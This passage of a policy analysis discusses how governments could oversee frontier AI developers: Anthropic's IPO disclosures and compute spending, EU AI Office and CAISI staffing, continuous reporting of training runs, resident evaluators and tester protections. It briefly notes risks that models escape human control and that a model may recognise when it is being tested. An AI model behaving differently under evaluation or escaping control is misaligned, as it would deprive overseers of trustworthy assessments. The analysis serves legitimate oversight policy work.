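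Anthropic could afford a short pause despite the contracts. At least 66 percent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If the same share applies to the $70.7 billion, leaving all of that capacity idle for 30 days would waste about $3.8 billion, or 3 percent of the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. It could keep selling existing models during the pause. A year-long pause, however, would waste nearly $47 billion and give customers time to move to a competitor's newer model.

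Ordinary shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's managers, because its seven co-founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors can still apply pressure through the share price and by providing or withholding new money. Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and other suppliers took part in a $26 billion share purchase alongside the listing, so they gain as both suppliers and shareholders if Anthropic uses more computing power.

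OpenAI has been slower to go public. It filed confidentially for an offering in June, but Sam Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Doubts about investors' demand for AI stocks may have contributed.

### The case for public companies

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose what could hurt the investment. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to risks, including attacks by autonomous systems, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok, devoted only 38 pages to risks in its filing. Anthropic's listing also revealed facts about its computing costs that no AI law had required it to publish.

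Companies that mislead investors face legal risk, and staff who report them could use the SEC's reward programme and the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Both are less useful against a danger that the company has already disclosed, because an accurate warning that models may escape human control is not fraud, however serious the risk.

The disclosures are also selective. Anthropic did not state how much it spends on safety research, although it had said earlier that safety received about 6 percent of its research computing in one week in July. According to Common Dreams, current law lets the SEC delay an offering but not block it on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

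Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes give them some power to keep that promise against other shareholders' wishes, but outsiders have no equivalent power to make them keep it. In February, Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause.

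Companies have also asked for regulation. Anthropic wants common limits on the pace of development but, as thezvi reads its filing, will not adopt them alone. That position makes sense for a company that fears losing customers to a faster rival. But a company that asks for regulation may not support the strictest effective law. Anthropic's draft would make an emergency stop harder to obtain than the FRONTIER Act would.

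### Staff, budgets and access

The European Union has the broadest legal powers over general-purpose models but few people to use them. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) puts the AI Office's staff at about 145, of whom roughly 35 supervise the most capable models, and suggests the work will probably need more than 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives almost the same figure for the evaluation unit. If the unit's staff worked only on the five largest developers, about seven officials would cover each company's models, security and incidents. By comparison, Anthropic has about 5,300 employees.

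EU pay scales make it hard for the office to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want. The office also has other work, and Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned it against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP, the think tank that gives this figure, estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center's budget would employ 27 engineers at the self-reported median pay of an Anthropic engineer, $557,000 a year, or cover about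 seven hours of computing at the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026.

The center faces constraints besides money. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a request that publication resume. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the center.

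Agencies would still depend on companies even with larger budgets. The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq explains. It still has to know that the model exists and which questions to ask. Testing does not remove this dependence either if the model recognises the test, a limitation Anthropic acknowledged to investors.

### Reporting during a run

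Under continuous reporting, a developer would tell an authority about events as they happened instead of waiting for a quarterly or annual filing. It could send a short notice when it starts a run, restarts one after a safety pause or first lets staff use the model. It could also send serious alerts from its monitoring automatically. The notices would not need to describe the model's design, so they would reveal fewer secrets than a full safety report.

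Sending every alert would overwhelm the recipients. If one agent run in a million produced an alert, a billion runs would produce 1,000. If 35 officials each checked one alert a day, they would need 29 working days to check them all. The developer would therefore have to filter the alerts first, and inspectors would need to check samples of the alerts it had left out.

Faster reporting would not have exposed the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it, so a law could also require developers to search their agents' logs within a set time, such as a week. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week and reported it within the next 72 hours, Australia could have known by about 29 June instead of 10 September.

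### Residents, flexible rules and protected testers

A resident evaluator with access to OpenAI's security records could have seen the Medicare entry on 12 August, 29 days before the company emailed Australia. The law would have to guarantee this access, which companies now control, and let evaluators report directly to officials. Placing two evaluators at each of the five largest developers would take ten people, equivalent to more than a quarter of the EU's present team for the most capable models.

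Ziosi and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Letting an agency update the rules addresses this dilemma, because an agency can change a threshold or a reporting form much faster than a legislature can. But CAISI's experience suggests that a government could weaken flexible rules just as quickly. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by fixing minimum duties in the statute and letting the agency add to them.

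A confidential register of training plans would gather several companies' secrets in one place, as the American draft rule would have done. Anthropic warns that state-backed hackers may try to steal its information and that outsiders may pressure its staff to share it. A shared register would attract the same people. Keeping code and model designs out of the register would limit the damage from a breach. The authority could publish each run's dates and approximate size after a delay, so outsiders could check whether a company had kept its promises.

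Legal protection for contractors and outside testers would give officials sources who may own no shares in the developer. But testers need the developer's permission to see its models, and may stay silent to keep their access. A useful law would therefore forbid developers from dismissing people or ending testers' access in retaliation for a report. Developers would still need to vet these people, since Anthropic warns that someone could seek a job under a false identity to steal its secrets.
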